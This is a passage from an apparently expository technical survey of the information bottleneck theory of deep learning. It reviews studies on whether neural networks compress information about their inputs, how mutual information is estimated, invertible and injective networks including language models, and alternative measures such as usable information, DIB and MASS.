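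Saxe and colleagues found that compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. A tanh network trained on 30 percent of the data compressed but overfitted. For linear networks, which have no activation function, they could calculate information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. Neither of two such networks compressed, but one generalized well and the other overfitted badly.

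In another experiment, they gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were nuisances that did not. Total information about the input, I(z;x), showed no compression phase. Information about the 70 nuisances grew at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore discard nuisance information without a visible fall in I(z;x), because what it learns about the relevant inputs outweighs the loss.

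### Infinite information and finite estimates

In the one-unit example, the exact output of the tanh unit always determines the input, however large the weight, so information is lost only when the output is rounded. At w = 1, using 60 bins instead of 30 raises the measured I(z;x) from about 4.9 to 5.9 bits, and each further doubling adds about one more bit. The true I(z;x) is the limit as the number of bins grows, and it is infinite, as is generally the case for noiseless functions of continuous inputs.

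If x can take only N equally likely values, I(z;x) is finite but does not change during training, because for almost any choice of weights in a tanh network, each input produces a different list of activations, even in a layer of two units. I(z;x) is therefore always log₂ N, which is 12 bits for 4,096 patterns. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) confirmed this on the 2017 task in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. As they made the bins smaller, the curves for all layers flattened out at 12 bits, so the fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured was not a fall in mutual information.

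Smaller bins also require more data. The usual plug-in estimate of entropy treats observed frequencies as true probabilities. With N samples, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples, and it reaches that limit when no two samples are alike. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, showed this by drawing 1,000 samples of D independent random bits. For fair bits the true entropy is D bits, but the estimate began to fall short at about D = 7 and levelled off near 10 bits, even at D = 20. The estimate for a wide layer can therefore stay at log₂ N at every epoch, regardless of how training changes the layer.

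### Noise and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, so that I(z;x) was finite and described the network as it actually operated. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 hardly affected accuracy. The network made 50 validation errors without noise and 51 at 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

These noisy networks did compress in some cases. The smallest example, a tanh unit with noise of 0.01, shows why. Its possible inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only 3 belongs to the positive class. If the inputs are equally likely and their outputs are much further apart than the noise, the unit holds 2 bits. A large weight and a suitable bias push the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together near −1. Once the noise makes these three indistinguishable, the unit holds only 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the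 label, so compression here produces a minimal sufficient representation.

In larger networks too, I(z;x) varied with how tightly the activations of each class clustered. Deterministic networks also formed such clusters, and Goldfeld and colleagues identified the binned estimate as a measure of them. The 2017 plots therefore showed a real change in the arrangement of activations but not a loss of information, since a decoder with enough precision could still tell inputs apart within a cluster.

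The approach works only for small networks, because the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one plot, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples for a theoretical guarantee that the error stayed within about 10 percent of the plotted range. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. They also found new evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related. The 2020 survey *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* similarly concludes from the experiments of Saxe and colleagues that any connection between the two is not a simple causal one.

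### When the input determines the label

A separate problem would remain even if researchers could measure information perfectly. In the three-bit example, the best representation was y for every β between 0 and 1 and a constant for every β above 1. In *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved that this happens whenever x determines y, meaning that each input has only one correct label.

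The reasoning is the same as in that example, with H(y) in place of one bit. Since I(z;y) can exceed neither I(z;x) nor H(y), the IB objective for β between 0 and 1 satisfies

H(y|z) + β I(z;x) ≥ H(y) − (1 − β) I(z;y) ≥ β H(y)

Both steps are equalities only when I(z;x) = I(z;y) = H(y), and z = y achieves this. For β above 1,

H(y|z) + β I(z;x) ≥ H(y) + (β − 1) I(z;x) ≥ H(y)

and the minimum requires I(z;x) = 0. At β = 1 exactly, every representation with I(z;x) = I(z;y) is equally good. For ten equally common digits, the optimum therefore stays at 3.3 bits as β rises from just above 0 to 1, then drops to nothing.

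When the input fully determines the label, three things follow. First, varying β reaches only the two ends of the compression curve, so it cannot produce gradually stronger compression. Second, trivial representations can reach every point in between. For example, a code that reveals the digit half the time and is otherwise blank holds 1.66 bits about both image and label, which is optimal at that size, but it doesn't group similar digits or do anything else one might want from a summary. Third, in a network that makes no errors, every layer must contain all H(Y) bits about the label. Later layers can hold less about the input than earlier ones, but they cannot trade accuracy for compression in the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed. Their labels were noisy, which made a smooth trade-off possible. If the labels are only slightly noisy, all three conclusions still hold approximately.

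Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with a noisy layer of two units and an estimate of I(z;x) as the penalty. Without the penalty (β = 0), the layer held about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, of information about the training images. Once β exceeded zero, the activations collapsed into ten compact clusters, one per digit, and the information fell to about H(y). At β ≈ 0.45, the activations collapsed into a single cluster. In theory this should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of optimization.

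They also proposed penalizing the square of I(z;x), which does give a different optimum for each β. The number of clusters then fell gradually, from ten to six to three to one. The groupings had no evident meaning. One run with three clusters put 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently.

These results weaken the idea of a trade-off curve, but not the minimal sufficient target. For a deterministic task, that target is the corner of the curve, where I(z;x) = I(z;y) = H(y), and optimizing the ordinary objective reaches it at any β between 0 and 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend the objective for this purpose because the choice of β hardly matters. In the VIB experiments of Alemi and colleagues, the information on MNIST fell below 3.3 bits at a β of only about 0.01. If the image determines the digit, the theorem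 of Kolchinsky and colleagues rules this out for the exact objective, so the early loss must come from the approximations used in training.

### Comparing the estimators

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, surveyed 20 studies that had plotted information planes. Five observed no compression, nine had inconsistent results, and six disputed a causal link between compression and generalization. Geiger argued that many of the results did not actually conflict, because the studies used the same axis labels for estimators that measure different quantities.

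Most estimators respond to the geometry of the activations. With bins of fixed width, the estimate falls if activations form tight clusters, but also if the whole cloud of activations shrinks. The estimate also depends on the number of units in the layer. In a network with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units, the third layer appeared to hold less information about the input than the fourth throughout training. The data processing inequality rules this out for the true values, and the third layer's estimate was lower because its two units had fewer combinations of bins available.

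Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) removed the effect of overall scale by adjusting the estimator to the activations at each epoch. Compression then appeared in some networks without saturating units, so saturation is not the only cause. The amount of compression varied widely between random starting points, and a penalty on large weights increased it. Only compression in the last layer correlated with generalization. Geiger considers this plausible because the last layer expresses the network's confidence, and as confidence grows, fewer distinct outputs remain.

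A few studies avoided infinite information by using units with a finite number of values. Nguyen-Tang and Choi used random binary units, which let them calculate both quantities exactly. Information about the input rose throughout training, even with a penalty intended to reduce it. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, rounded activations to a limited number of levels during training. They observed compression only in the last hidden layer of tanh networks and in no hidden layer of ReLU networks. Wider networks lost no information even at low precision.

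Geiger concluded that a network can classify well without a minimal representation. Wide and convolutional layers often give every test image a distinct binned code, and networks with these layers still perform very well. The conclusion is sound for accuracy and does not contradict the invariance theorem, which shows a benefit of minimality but does not require it for accuracy.

### Binary networks

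Six years later, Nothnagel and Geiger returned to the question with networks small enough to measure mutual information. Each unit in the layers they studied outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of d units has at most 2^d states. Since the input determines the state, I(z;x) equals the entropy H(z). A plug-in estimate is reliable only if there are enough samples for the number of states. About 800 samples suffice for seven units and 10,000 for ten.

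This requirement casts doubt on several earlier studies. A layer of 20 binary units has about a million states, but MNIST contains only 70,000 images. Eight units with 8-bit activations, as in some networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, have about 10¹⁹ states, which would require about 10³⁵ samples. The objection applies to estimates for unseen images, but not to calculations that cover every possible input, as they can in the 4,096-pattern task.

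Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each on that task and on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They measured compression as the fall in I(z;x) from its maximum to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the maximum. All groups of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the fall was at least 25 percent.

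One MNIST network, with 96.8 percent accuracy, came close to a minimal sufficient representation. Its last hidden layer finished with slightly more than 3.32 bits, about the information in a ten-way label, which suggests that the layer mapped nearly all images to ten binary patterns. This is better evidence of compression than the earlier plots, because the measured fall is a loss of information that no decoder could recover.

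But the timing did not match the 2017 account. In the three cases that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted in detail, I(z;x) was highest at the first epoch, presumably because random initial weights give many different binary patterns. In a CIFAR-10 network, information about the input fell early, before information about the label had risen much, and accuracy reached only 53.3 percent. The compression measure is also positive whenever information peaks before training ends, even if it is rising again in the last epochs.

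To test the link with generalization, they computed rank correlations between I(z;x) and validation accuracy. A negative value means that networks with less information about the input did better:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide layer, then narrow ones | −0.76 | −0.36 | not tested |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) | −0.64 |
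| Small network | 0.38 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Network with a bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Hourglass network | 0.78 | 0.60 | not tested |

Of the study's 19 correlations, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. Their sign depended on the architecture, not the dataset. Some of the positive correlations arose because the researchers varied the width of one layer from two to ten units in the bottleneck and hourglass networks. Two binary units have only four states, too few to distinguish ten classes, so such a narrow layer reduces both information and accuracy.

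Strong weight decay can have a similar effect. Nothnagel and Geiger note that a representation can become smaller by losing irrelevant information or by losing information the task needs. I(z;x) alone cannot distinguish the two. The invariance theorem concerns the excess I(z;x) − I(z;y), so a fairer test of minimality would correlate that excess with accuracy among equally sufficient representations. The study does refute the simpler claim that less information about the input generally means better performance.

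### A language model in the information plane

These methods cannot handle large language models, but Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, plotted an information plane for OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published intermediate versions from its training. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Here x is the current token or the last two, three or four tokens, and y is the same number of tokens from the text that follows.

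Their estimator replaces bins with overlapping regions:

1. Scale the list of activations for each token to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions and measure how closely the activations align with each.
3. Convert the 100 similarities into probabilities with a softmax, whose sharpness depends on the number of activations in the layer.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy. Do the same separately for each value of x, and subtract the average of the separate entropies from the overall one.

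Averaging the result over layers and dividing by log 100 gives the estimate of I(z;x). Replacing x with y gives the estimate of I(z;y). Conklin and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 samples of web text.

In OLMo2 7B, information about the current token and information about the next token both rose early in training. As the prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one held steady. With longer stretches of text, both fell in the later phase. The pattern persisted with 50 reference directions and on two other datasets. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter version compressed little, as did a model of similar size from another family. Size was not the only factor, since Pythia 6.9B, trained on far less text than OLMo2 7B, was still expanding late in training, while the smaller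 Pythia 1.4B compressed.

The paper concludes that training approaches optimal compression, meaning that I(z;y) comes close to I(z;x). Across 47 models from six families, the ratio I(z;y)/I(z;x) had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. I(z;x) alone had a correlation of −0.38, and I(z;y) alone had almost none. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). The models also differ in data and training methods, so these correlations do not show that compression caused the better scores.

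The earlier objections apply in part. True mutual information is finite because x is a token or a short sequence, but if the exact activations always identify the current token, I(z;x) equals that token's entropy throughout training and cannot fall. The estimator softly assigns activations to reference directions, which acts like noise that the model itself does not have. By the data processing inequality, the estimate is a lower bound on the true information, apart from sampling error. A fall in the estimate shows that activations for different tokens have become harder to distinguish by direction at that level of noise, which is a geometric finding of the kind Geiger described.

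The 100 reference directions also limit the estimate to at most 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token in any of the fully trained models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing models or stages of training, and Conklin and colleagues say they do not claim to measure the true entropy.

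Saturation at log₂ N is not a problem for single tokens, because the samples contain many tokens and there are only 100 directions. It does affect long sequences. If a four-token sequence occurs only once, there is no variation among its activations to measure, so the estimator overstates the information. Conklin and colleagues report that their four-token estimates are noisy, and some cross the supposed optimum.

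That optimum, the line I(z;y) = I(z;x), follows from the data processing inequality if z depends on y only through x. In the single-token analysis, x is the current token, but the activations z also depend on the tokens before it. After "The capital of France is", they may carry information about the next token that the word "is" does not. The inequality then no longer guarantees that I(z;y) ≤ I(z;x), and a ratio near 1 does not show that the model has discarded everything irrelevant. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for large vocabularies. Their results establish a two-phase pattern in a large language model, but not how close its representations are to minimal.

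### Theory that still links compression to generalization

These experiments don't rule out that compression helps when it occurs. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved bounds on the generalization error, the gap between training and test performance, that tighten as hidden layers hold less unnecessary information. In many of their experiments, across several architectures, the amount of this information correlated with the generalization error. They state that controlling it is one way to control the error but "not the only or necessary way". This is consistent with the networks of Saxe and colleagues that generalized without compressing, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large.

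Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed the quantity to be compressed. Their theory uses synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For N features, they define it as

I(x;y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(x₋ᵢ;y) + I(xᵢ;y)]

where xᵢ is one feature and x₋ᵢ is all the others. Suppose y is 1 when two fair bits differ and 0 when they agree. Neither bit alone says anything about y, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If both bits are copies of y, it is −1 bit, because they are redundant.

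Westphal and colleagues argue that if two functions have the same total information about data and noise, the more synergistic one depends less on data and noise individually and should generalize better. They describe the equal-information assumption as only crudely comparable to equal training accuracy. In networks of 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, a measure of synergy between images and random alterations to them correlated at −0.79 with the generalization gap.

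Compression phases appeared for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, when the horizontal axis showed a synergy-based term. With the standard measure, a compression phase appeared only for tanh. They still estimated information by binning, arguing that they needed trends, not exact values. Because their horizontal axis no longer shows I(z;x), a decrease along it is evidence about how a network combines its inputs. A ReLU network could show such a decrease while its layers still determined every input exactly.

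## Networks that keep the whole input, and new measures of what is retained, 2018 to 2020

Disputes over estimators made it hard to tell whether ordinary networks lose information about their inputs. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, avoided the problem by building an image classifier whose hidden layers cannot lose any. Running the network backwards from its last convolutional layer recovers the original photograph. One version classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as a standard network, so hidden layers do not have to discard information to generalize.

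### A classifier that runs backwards

Ordinary layers are hard to reverse because ReLU units turn every negative number into zero and pooling merges neighbouring activations. An i-RevNet still uses ReLU units, but places them where they cannot destroy anything. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

a′ = S(b) and b′ = a + G(b)

G is a short stack of convolutions and ReLU units, and S only rearranges numbers. To reverse the block, one undoes the rearrangement to get b, computes G(b) again and subtracts it from b′ to get a. G therefore doesn't need to be invertible. For example, suppose that G squares its input and S does nothing. The pair (3, 5) becomes (5, 28), and 28 − 5² gives back the 3, even though squaring isn't invertible because it loses a number's sign.

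The rearrangement S replaces pooling. Most image networks shrink the image from layer to layer to save computation. S shrinks it without losing information by moving the four pixels of each 2-by-2 square into four separate channels. The image becomes half as high and half as wide, with four times as many numbers at each position.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. They compared them with a ResNet and with a RevNet, an earlier design that has similar blocks but also some irreversible steps:

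| Network | Parameters, millions | Validation error, percent | Invertible hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 | 24.7 | No |
| RevNet | 28 | 25.2 | No |
| i-RevNet, wide | 181 | 24.7 | Yes |
| i-RevNet, narrow | 29 | 26.7 | Yes |

The i-RevNet needed seven times as many parameters as the ResNet to match its accuracy. At about the same size as the RevNet, it was 1.5 percentage points less accurate. The paper attributes this gap to the i-RevNet's narrower early layers and to limited tuning. Photographs reconstructed by inverting the network from its last convolutional layer differed from the originals by about 3 parts in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

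The classifier as a whole discards information only at the end, where it averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores. In the narrow version, the averaging alone reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks keep all the information in their input, because this network's architecture forced it to do so. It doesn't contradict the invariance theorem either. When z determines x, the theorem's limit on nuisance information is all the information in the image beyond the label, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any invariance.

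The layers of an i-RevNet change only how the information is arranged. Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features at each depth, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Both a linear classifier and one that copies the label of the nearest training image became more accurate from block to block, much as they did on a ResNet. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the researchers kept fewer than about 200 of the directions in which the final features vary most.

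Jacobsen and colleagues also measured how small changes to an image affect the final features. For a typical image, 10,000 of the 150,528 possible directions of change accounted for 97 percent of the total effect, measured in squared distance. The network thus shrinks most differences between images until they are tiny but never zero. The paper calls this contraction and suggests that it, rather than loss of information, explains why deep networks generalize, though the distinction matters only for a decoder precise enough to read the tiny differences.

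### Language models also keep their inputs apart

The designers of i-RevNet had to impose invertibility. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that ordinary language models keep all their inputs distinct without any special design. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard architecture, which predict the next token from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, then after any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes below 1, different prompts have different last-token activations with probability one. The proof has three steps:

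1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the weights, meaning a very smooth one that a power series can describe near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. One can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of making the prompts collide.
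3. A gradient step stretches and bends the space of weights but does not flatten a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore cannot bring about a collision either.

The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it does not establish how far apart the activations are. Storing numbers at low precision can also produce collisions.

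For these models, the exact last-token activations contain all H(x) bits of the prompt before and after training, so training cannot compress them in Shannon's sense. How far they are from minimal depends on the task. They are far from minimal if the task is to tell whether a review is favourable. But even a minimal sufficient representation for next-token prediction would have to distinguish nearly all prompts, because two prompts rarely imply exactly the same probabilities for the next token.

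### Information that survives noise in the weights

Achille and colleagues accepted that image classifiers fail the original test, because one can reconstruct an image from a trained classifier's last-layer activations. The task needs only the label, so the activations "cannot be minimal". They proposed measuring the information the trained network uses instead of the information some decoder could extract.

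Their measure relies on the Fisher information matrix F, which they also used to measure sharpness. The definition imagines adding Gaussian noise n to the trained weights w, with covariance βF⁻¹. Weights that matter little to the predictions get a lot of noise, and weights that matter get little. The effective information is what the activations still reveal about the input:

I_eff,β(x;z) = I(x;zₙ), where zₙ = f_{w+n}(x)

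Here f_w is the function that computes the activations. The noise is hypothetical, and the network never runs with it. The coefficient β sets the penalty on information in the weights, so a larger β allows more noise.

In the three-bit example, let each bit be −1 or 1, and suppose that a layer copies y and n1 into two units, each through a weight of 1. The next layer reads only the first unit. A decoder with access to the activations recovers both bits. But changing the weight into the second unit does not affect the predictions, so its Fisher information is zero and the noise on it has no limit, which hides n1. The weight into the first unit affects the predictions, so for small β it gets little noise and y can still be recovered. The effective information is about 1 bit, although I(z;x) is 2 bits.

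Achille and colleagues then connected this quantity to the information in the weights. A single unit z = wx shows the idea. Noise with variance β/F in the weight gives the output a standard deviation of |x|√(β/F). A small change d in the input moves the output by wd. The squared ratio of the two, per unit of d², is the Fisher information that the noisy output carries about the input:

w²F/(βx²)

As F falls, changes in the input become harder to detect in the output. Reducing how sensitive the activations are to the input, here by making w smaller, has the same effect. (The paper's general formula uses F where the derivation calls for an inverse, which would put x² in the numerator here. The quantity still goes to zero with F.)

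The conversion from Fisher information to bits uses an approximation that holds when the activations almost determine the input. It fails when the activations retain little about the input, which is the case that matters most for minimality. As the Fisher information about the input goes to zero, the formula tends to minus infinity, although the true information is never negative. The formula also gives minus infinity for any layer with fewer units than the input has components. The result supports the claim that less information in the weights means less effective information in the activations, but it cannot be used to measure how close a layer is to minimal.

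The paper's experiments don't fill this gap, because none of them estimates the effective information in a network's activations. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, smaller batches led to much lower Fisher information in the weights. Networks trained on fewer of the ten classes also ended with less Fisher information, as one would expect if it reflects what they have learned.

### Information that a given decoder can use

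Mutual information assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restricted the decoder to a stated family V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Let H_V(y|z) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach when it predicts y from z, and H_V(y) the lowest it can reach without z. The usable information is the difference:

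I_V(z→y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y|z)

If a decoder in V outputs certain probabilities for y at some value of z, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities for every z. Ignoring z is therefore always an option, so the difference is never negative. If V contains all possible decoders, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

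An encrypted copy of the input shows how far the two measures can diverge. Write a ⊕ b for the bit that is 1 when a and b differ. The three bits (y, n1, n2) can be scrambled into

z = (y ⊕ n1, y ⊕ n2, y ⊕ n1 ⊕ n2)

The scrambled copy loses no information. Combining all three of its bits with ⊕ gives y, combining the last two gives n1, and combining the first and last gives n2. But each original bit depends on at least two scrambled bits and is uncorrelated with any single one, so the best linear classifier can only guess.

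| Representation | I(z;x), bits | I(z;y), bits | Usable by a linear classifier, bits about y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (y, n1, n2) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled copy of x | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A network with a hidden layer can learn to unscramble the copy, so the usable information is 1 bit for a family that includes such networks. If an earlier layer does the unscrambling, a linear classifier can read y as well. Processing has then raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted text, which determines the plain text but is useless to a language-processing program until someone decrypts it. In their account, the layers of a deep network similarly make information about the label easier to use, though they cannot add any.

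Usable information also depends on direction. Cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A decoder with limited computing time can compute the output of such a function from its input, but can't recover the input from the output.

Restricting the decoder makes estimation much easier too. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, even when the data have many dimensions. The measure can also differ between cases where mutual information is the same. In a video of digits that move by fixed rules, all pairs of frames have the same mutual information. But usable information, computed with a particular image-prediction network as the decoder family, was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

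Two papers from 2026 still use the definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* uses it to compare representations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses a version for single examples, which is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring the input.

### Minimal sufficiency for a chosen decoder

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, use this measure to redefine both sufficiency and minimality. They cite invertible networks as evidence that generalization does not require a small I(z;x). They call a representation V-sufficient if it has as much usable information about the label as possible. VIB uses the same quantity as a lower bound on I(z;y), but they regard it as the right criterion rather than an approximation.

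Minimality is harder to adapt, because a classifier that outputs "cat" or "dog" cannot predict a whole image. Dubois and colleagues instead ask whether decoders in V can tell apart images with the same label. They take all the cats, assign them arbitrary labels, and measure how well a decoder can predict these labels from z. They average the result over all such labellings and all classes, and call it I_V(z→Dec(x)). A V-sufficient representation is V-minimal if this average is as small as possible. The training objective, the Decodable Information Bottleneck (DIB), is

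minimize −I_V(z→y) + β I_V(z→Dec(x))

The main theorem states that with a V-minimal V-sufficient representation, every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also reaches the lowest achievable test loss. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some classifier is perfect on the training images but wrong about certain test images of cats.
2. Label the training cats 1 and all other cats 0. This is one of the arbitrary labellings.
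3. The classifier treats some of the other cats differently from the training cats, so a slightly modified version of it can predict the labelling better than chance.
4. The representation therefore has usable information about an arbitrary labelling, which contradicts V-minimality.

The theorem assumes that each input has only one correct label, that inputs and representations take finitely many values, and that the training set has at least one example of every class. The family V must also be flexible enough to allow the modification in step 3, as neural networks are. When V contains all decoders, the definition reduces to ordinary minimal sufficiency.

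A stronger limitation is that the theorem concerns a representation that is optimal for the true distribution, including images nobody has seen. Under these assumptions, an encoder can produce such a representation by determining the label and outputting only that. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the work of classification from the classifier to the encoder. The theorem guarantees that the classifier generalizes once the encoder does, but does not explain how an encoder learns to generalize from a finite training set.

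In practice, the method attaches several extra classifiers to the encoder, usually three or four for each class. Each tries to predict a fixed random labelling of the images in that class, while the encoder learns to make it fail. To test the theorem's claim about every classifier, the researchers froze the encoder and searched for the worst one, which fits the CIFAR-10 training images but does as badly as possible on the test images:

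| Training of the encoder | Test loss, worst classifier | Test loss, average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| DIB, for a larger family than the classifier's | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| DIB, for a smaller family | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| DIB, for the same family | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Matching the penalty to the classifier worked best. Minimality for a larger family of classifiers implies minimality for every smaller one, so in theory it should work equally well, but it is harder to estimate. These results come from a setting chosen to suit the theory, with a fully connected encoder and no other regularization. In ordinary classification, DIB did slightly worse than dropout.

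The researchers also overlaid MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs, much as Achille and Soatto had done. As β rose, a classifier from the same family became worse at identifying the digits.

Dubois and colleagues then applied the measure to 562 convolutional networks they had trained without the DIB penalty. Networks whose hidden layers had less usable information about arbitrary labellings tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for a measure of sharpness and 0.35 for one based on the size of the weights. In an earlier study by other researchers, however, the same type of sharpness measure had reached 0.48. The results support a link between minimality and generalization in ordinary networks, provided that minimality is measured by the information later layers can use, but they do not show that one causes the other.

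One NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) noticed a mismatch between the theory and the experiments. According to the theory, the worst classifier should do best where the representation is minimal but still sufficient, which the reviewer placed at a β of about 0.01. It did best at β = 10, where the representation had already lost much of its usable information about the label. The same reviewer found the advantage over VIB in removing nuisances very small. Another reviewer asked how to choose V, since a poor choice can make the representation worse.

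### A measure for networks without noise

Cvitkovic and Koliander restricted the encoder instead of the decoder. They call a sufficient representation f(x) minimal achievable if f belongs to a given set of functions, such as those a certain network can compute, and no further irreversible processing within that set leaves it sufficient. To find one, they needed a substitute for mutual information, which is infinite for noiseless continuous networks. Their substitute is conserved differential information:

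C(x,f(x)) = H(f(x)) − E[log J_f(x)]

H is the entropy of a continuous variable, which can be negative, and J_f(x) measures how much f stretches or shrinks volumes near x. Suppose that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

| Function | H(f(x)), bits | Average log J, bits | C, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) = 2x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| f(x) = \|x\| | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling x spreads out the values but loses no information, and the stretching term cancels the increase in entropy. Taking the absolute value loses the sign, which is one bit. Mutual information is infinite in all three cases. Cvitkovic and Koliander proved that further processing with the same number of outputs never increases C, and leaves it unchanged only if the processing is reversible almost everywhere.

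Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic (MASS) learning adds β C(x,f(x)) to an estimate of H(y|f(x)). Computing the stretching term is slow, so training takes about eight times as long as usual. The formula for C also fails in the ideal case for classification. If a network mapped all cats to a single point, both terms of C would be minus infinity, and their difference would be undefined.

The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The test loss in the table is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes:

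| Training method | Test accuracy, percent | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 81.7 | 1.45 |
| VIB, β = 0.0001 | 81.2 | 1.46 |
| MASS, β = 0 | 81.5 | 1.43 |
| MASS, β = 0.00001 | 81.6 | 1.36 |
| MASS, β = 0.0001 | 80.6 | 1.33 |
| MASS, β = 0.001 | 75.8 | 1.66 |

A small penalty made the predicted probabilities somewhat more reliable but did not improve accuracy, and a larger one reduced accuracy. In a small fully connected network, MASS was about 48 percent accurate, compared with about 53 percent for ordinary training. MASS networks were as good as or better than others at recognizing images from a different dataset. But they did about as well with β = 0, so the authors suspect this advantage comes from how MASS computes its predictions, not from minimality.

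Cvitkovic and Koliander also tracked the terms of C while training the small network with ordinary cross-entropy. They concluded that ordinary training does not seem to minimize C implicitly, because the terms changed differently than under MASS. One possible reason they gave for their modest results is that treating machine learning as a search for minimal sufficient statistics may not be productive.

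### Whether the new definitions change the thesis

One could object that using effective or usable information defends the thesis by changing it. In the original theorem, no decoder can recover a nuisance from z if I(z;x) is minimal and the input determines the label. An i-RevNet's hidden layers, however, contain every nuisance in the photograph. Calling them nearly minimal because the classifier ignores most of what they contain would change the claim from one about what a representation contains to one about how a network uses it.

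Achille and colleagues would answer that only information the network can use affects its behaviour. They argue that a network doesn't have to destroy the rest, but the trained classifier has no access to it. This answer is convincing for predictions. If changing the lighting in a photograph never changes the output, the classifier is invariant to lighting even if an earlier layer records it precisely. The new claims also connect invariance on future inputs to quantities that researchers can estimate from training data, so they do more than restate that networks ignore what they don't use.

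However, the original theorem does not hold for all of the new definitions. Effective information is the true mutual information between the input and the noisy activations zₙ, so the theorem applies to zₙ as long as zₙ remains sufficient despite the noise. For usable information, the first step of the proof fails because usable information can increase with processing. V-minimality provides a partial replacement. When its minimum of zero is reached, no decoder in V can predict any labelling of the images within a class. No decoder in V can therefore predict a nuisance that is a function of the image and has no more values than there are labels, though a decoder outside V might.

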